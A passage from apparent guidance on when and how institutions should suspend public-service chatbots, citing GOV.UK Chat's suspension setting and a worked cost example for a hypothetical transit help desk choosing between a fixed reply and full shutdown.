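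*Turning GOV.UK Chat off* explains how staff with the right permissions can suspend the service by changing one setting, after which every request gets a "service unavailable" response. They have to leave a comment so that others can later see why they did it. The instructions leave the decision about whether to suspend the service to staff. An institution should settle the criteria in advance, because when a problem arises it will be under pressure to keep the service running, as New York did for well over a year after reporters exposed problems with its chatbot.

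An institution can usually suspend answers on one subject without turning off the whole system. Suppose 500 riders a day ask about lost property, 2% are told the wrong holding period, and each of those 10 riders loses a bag worth $50. The errors cost riders $500 a day. Having staff answer all 500 questions at $3 each would cost $1,500 a day, but replacing the Help Desk's answers on that subject with a fixed approved reply would cost almost nothing. Calder Bay should switch to a fixed reply as soon as it confirms an error that could cost someone more than a few dollars. It should suspend the whole Help Desk if staff can't find the cause, or if mistakes appear in unrelated subjects at once, as they might after a failed index update. Before restoring normal answers, staff should rerun the failed question and related questions about 20 times each.
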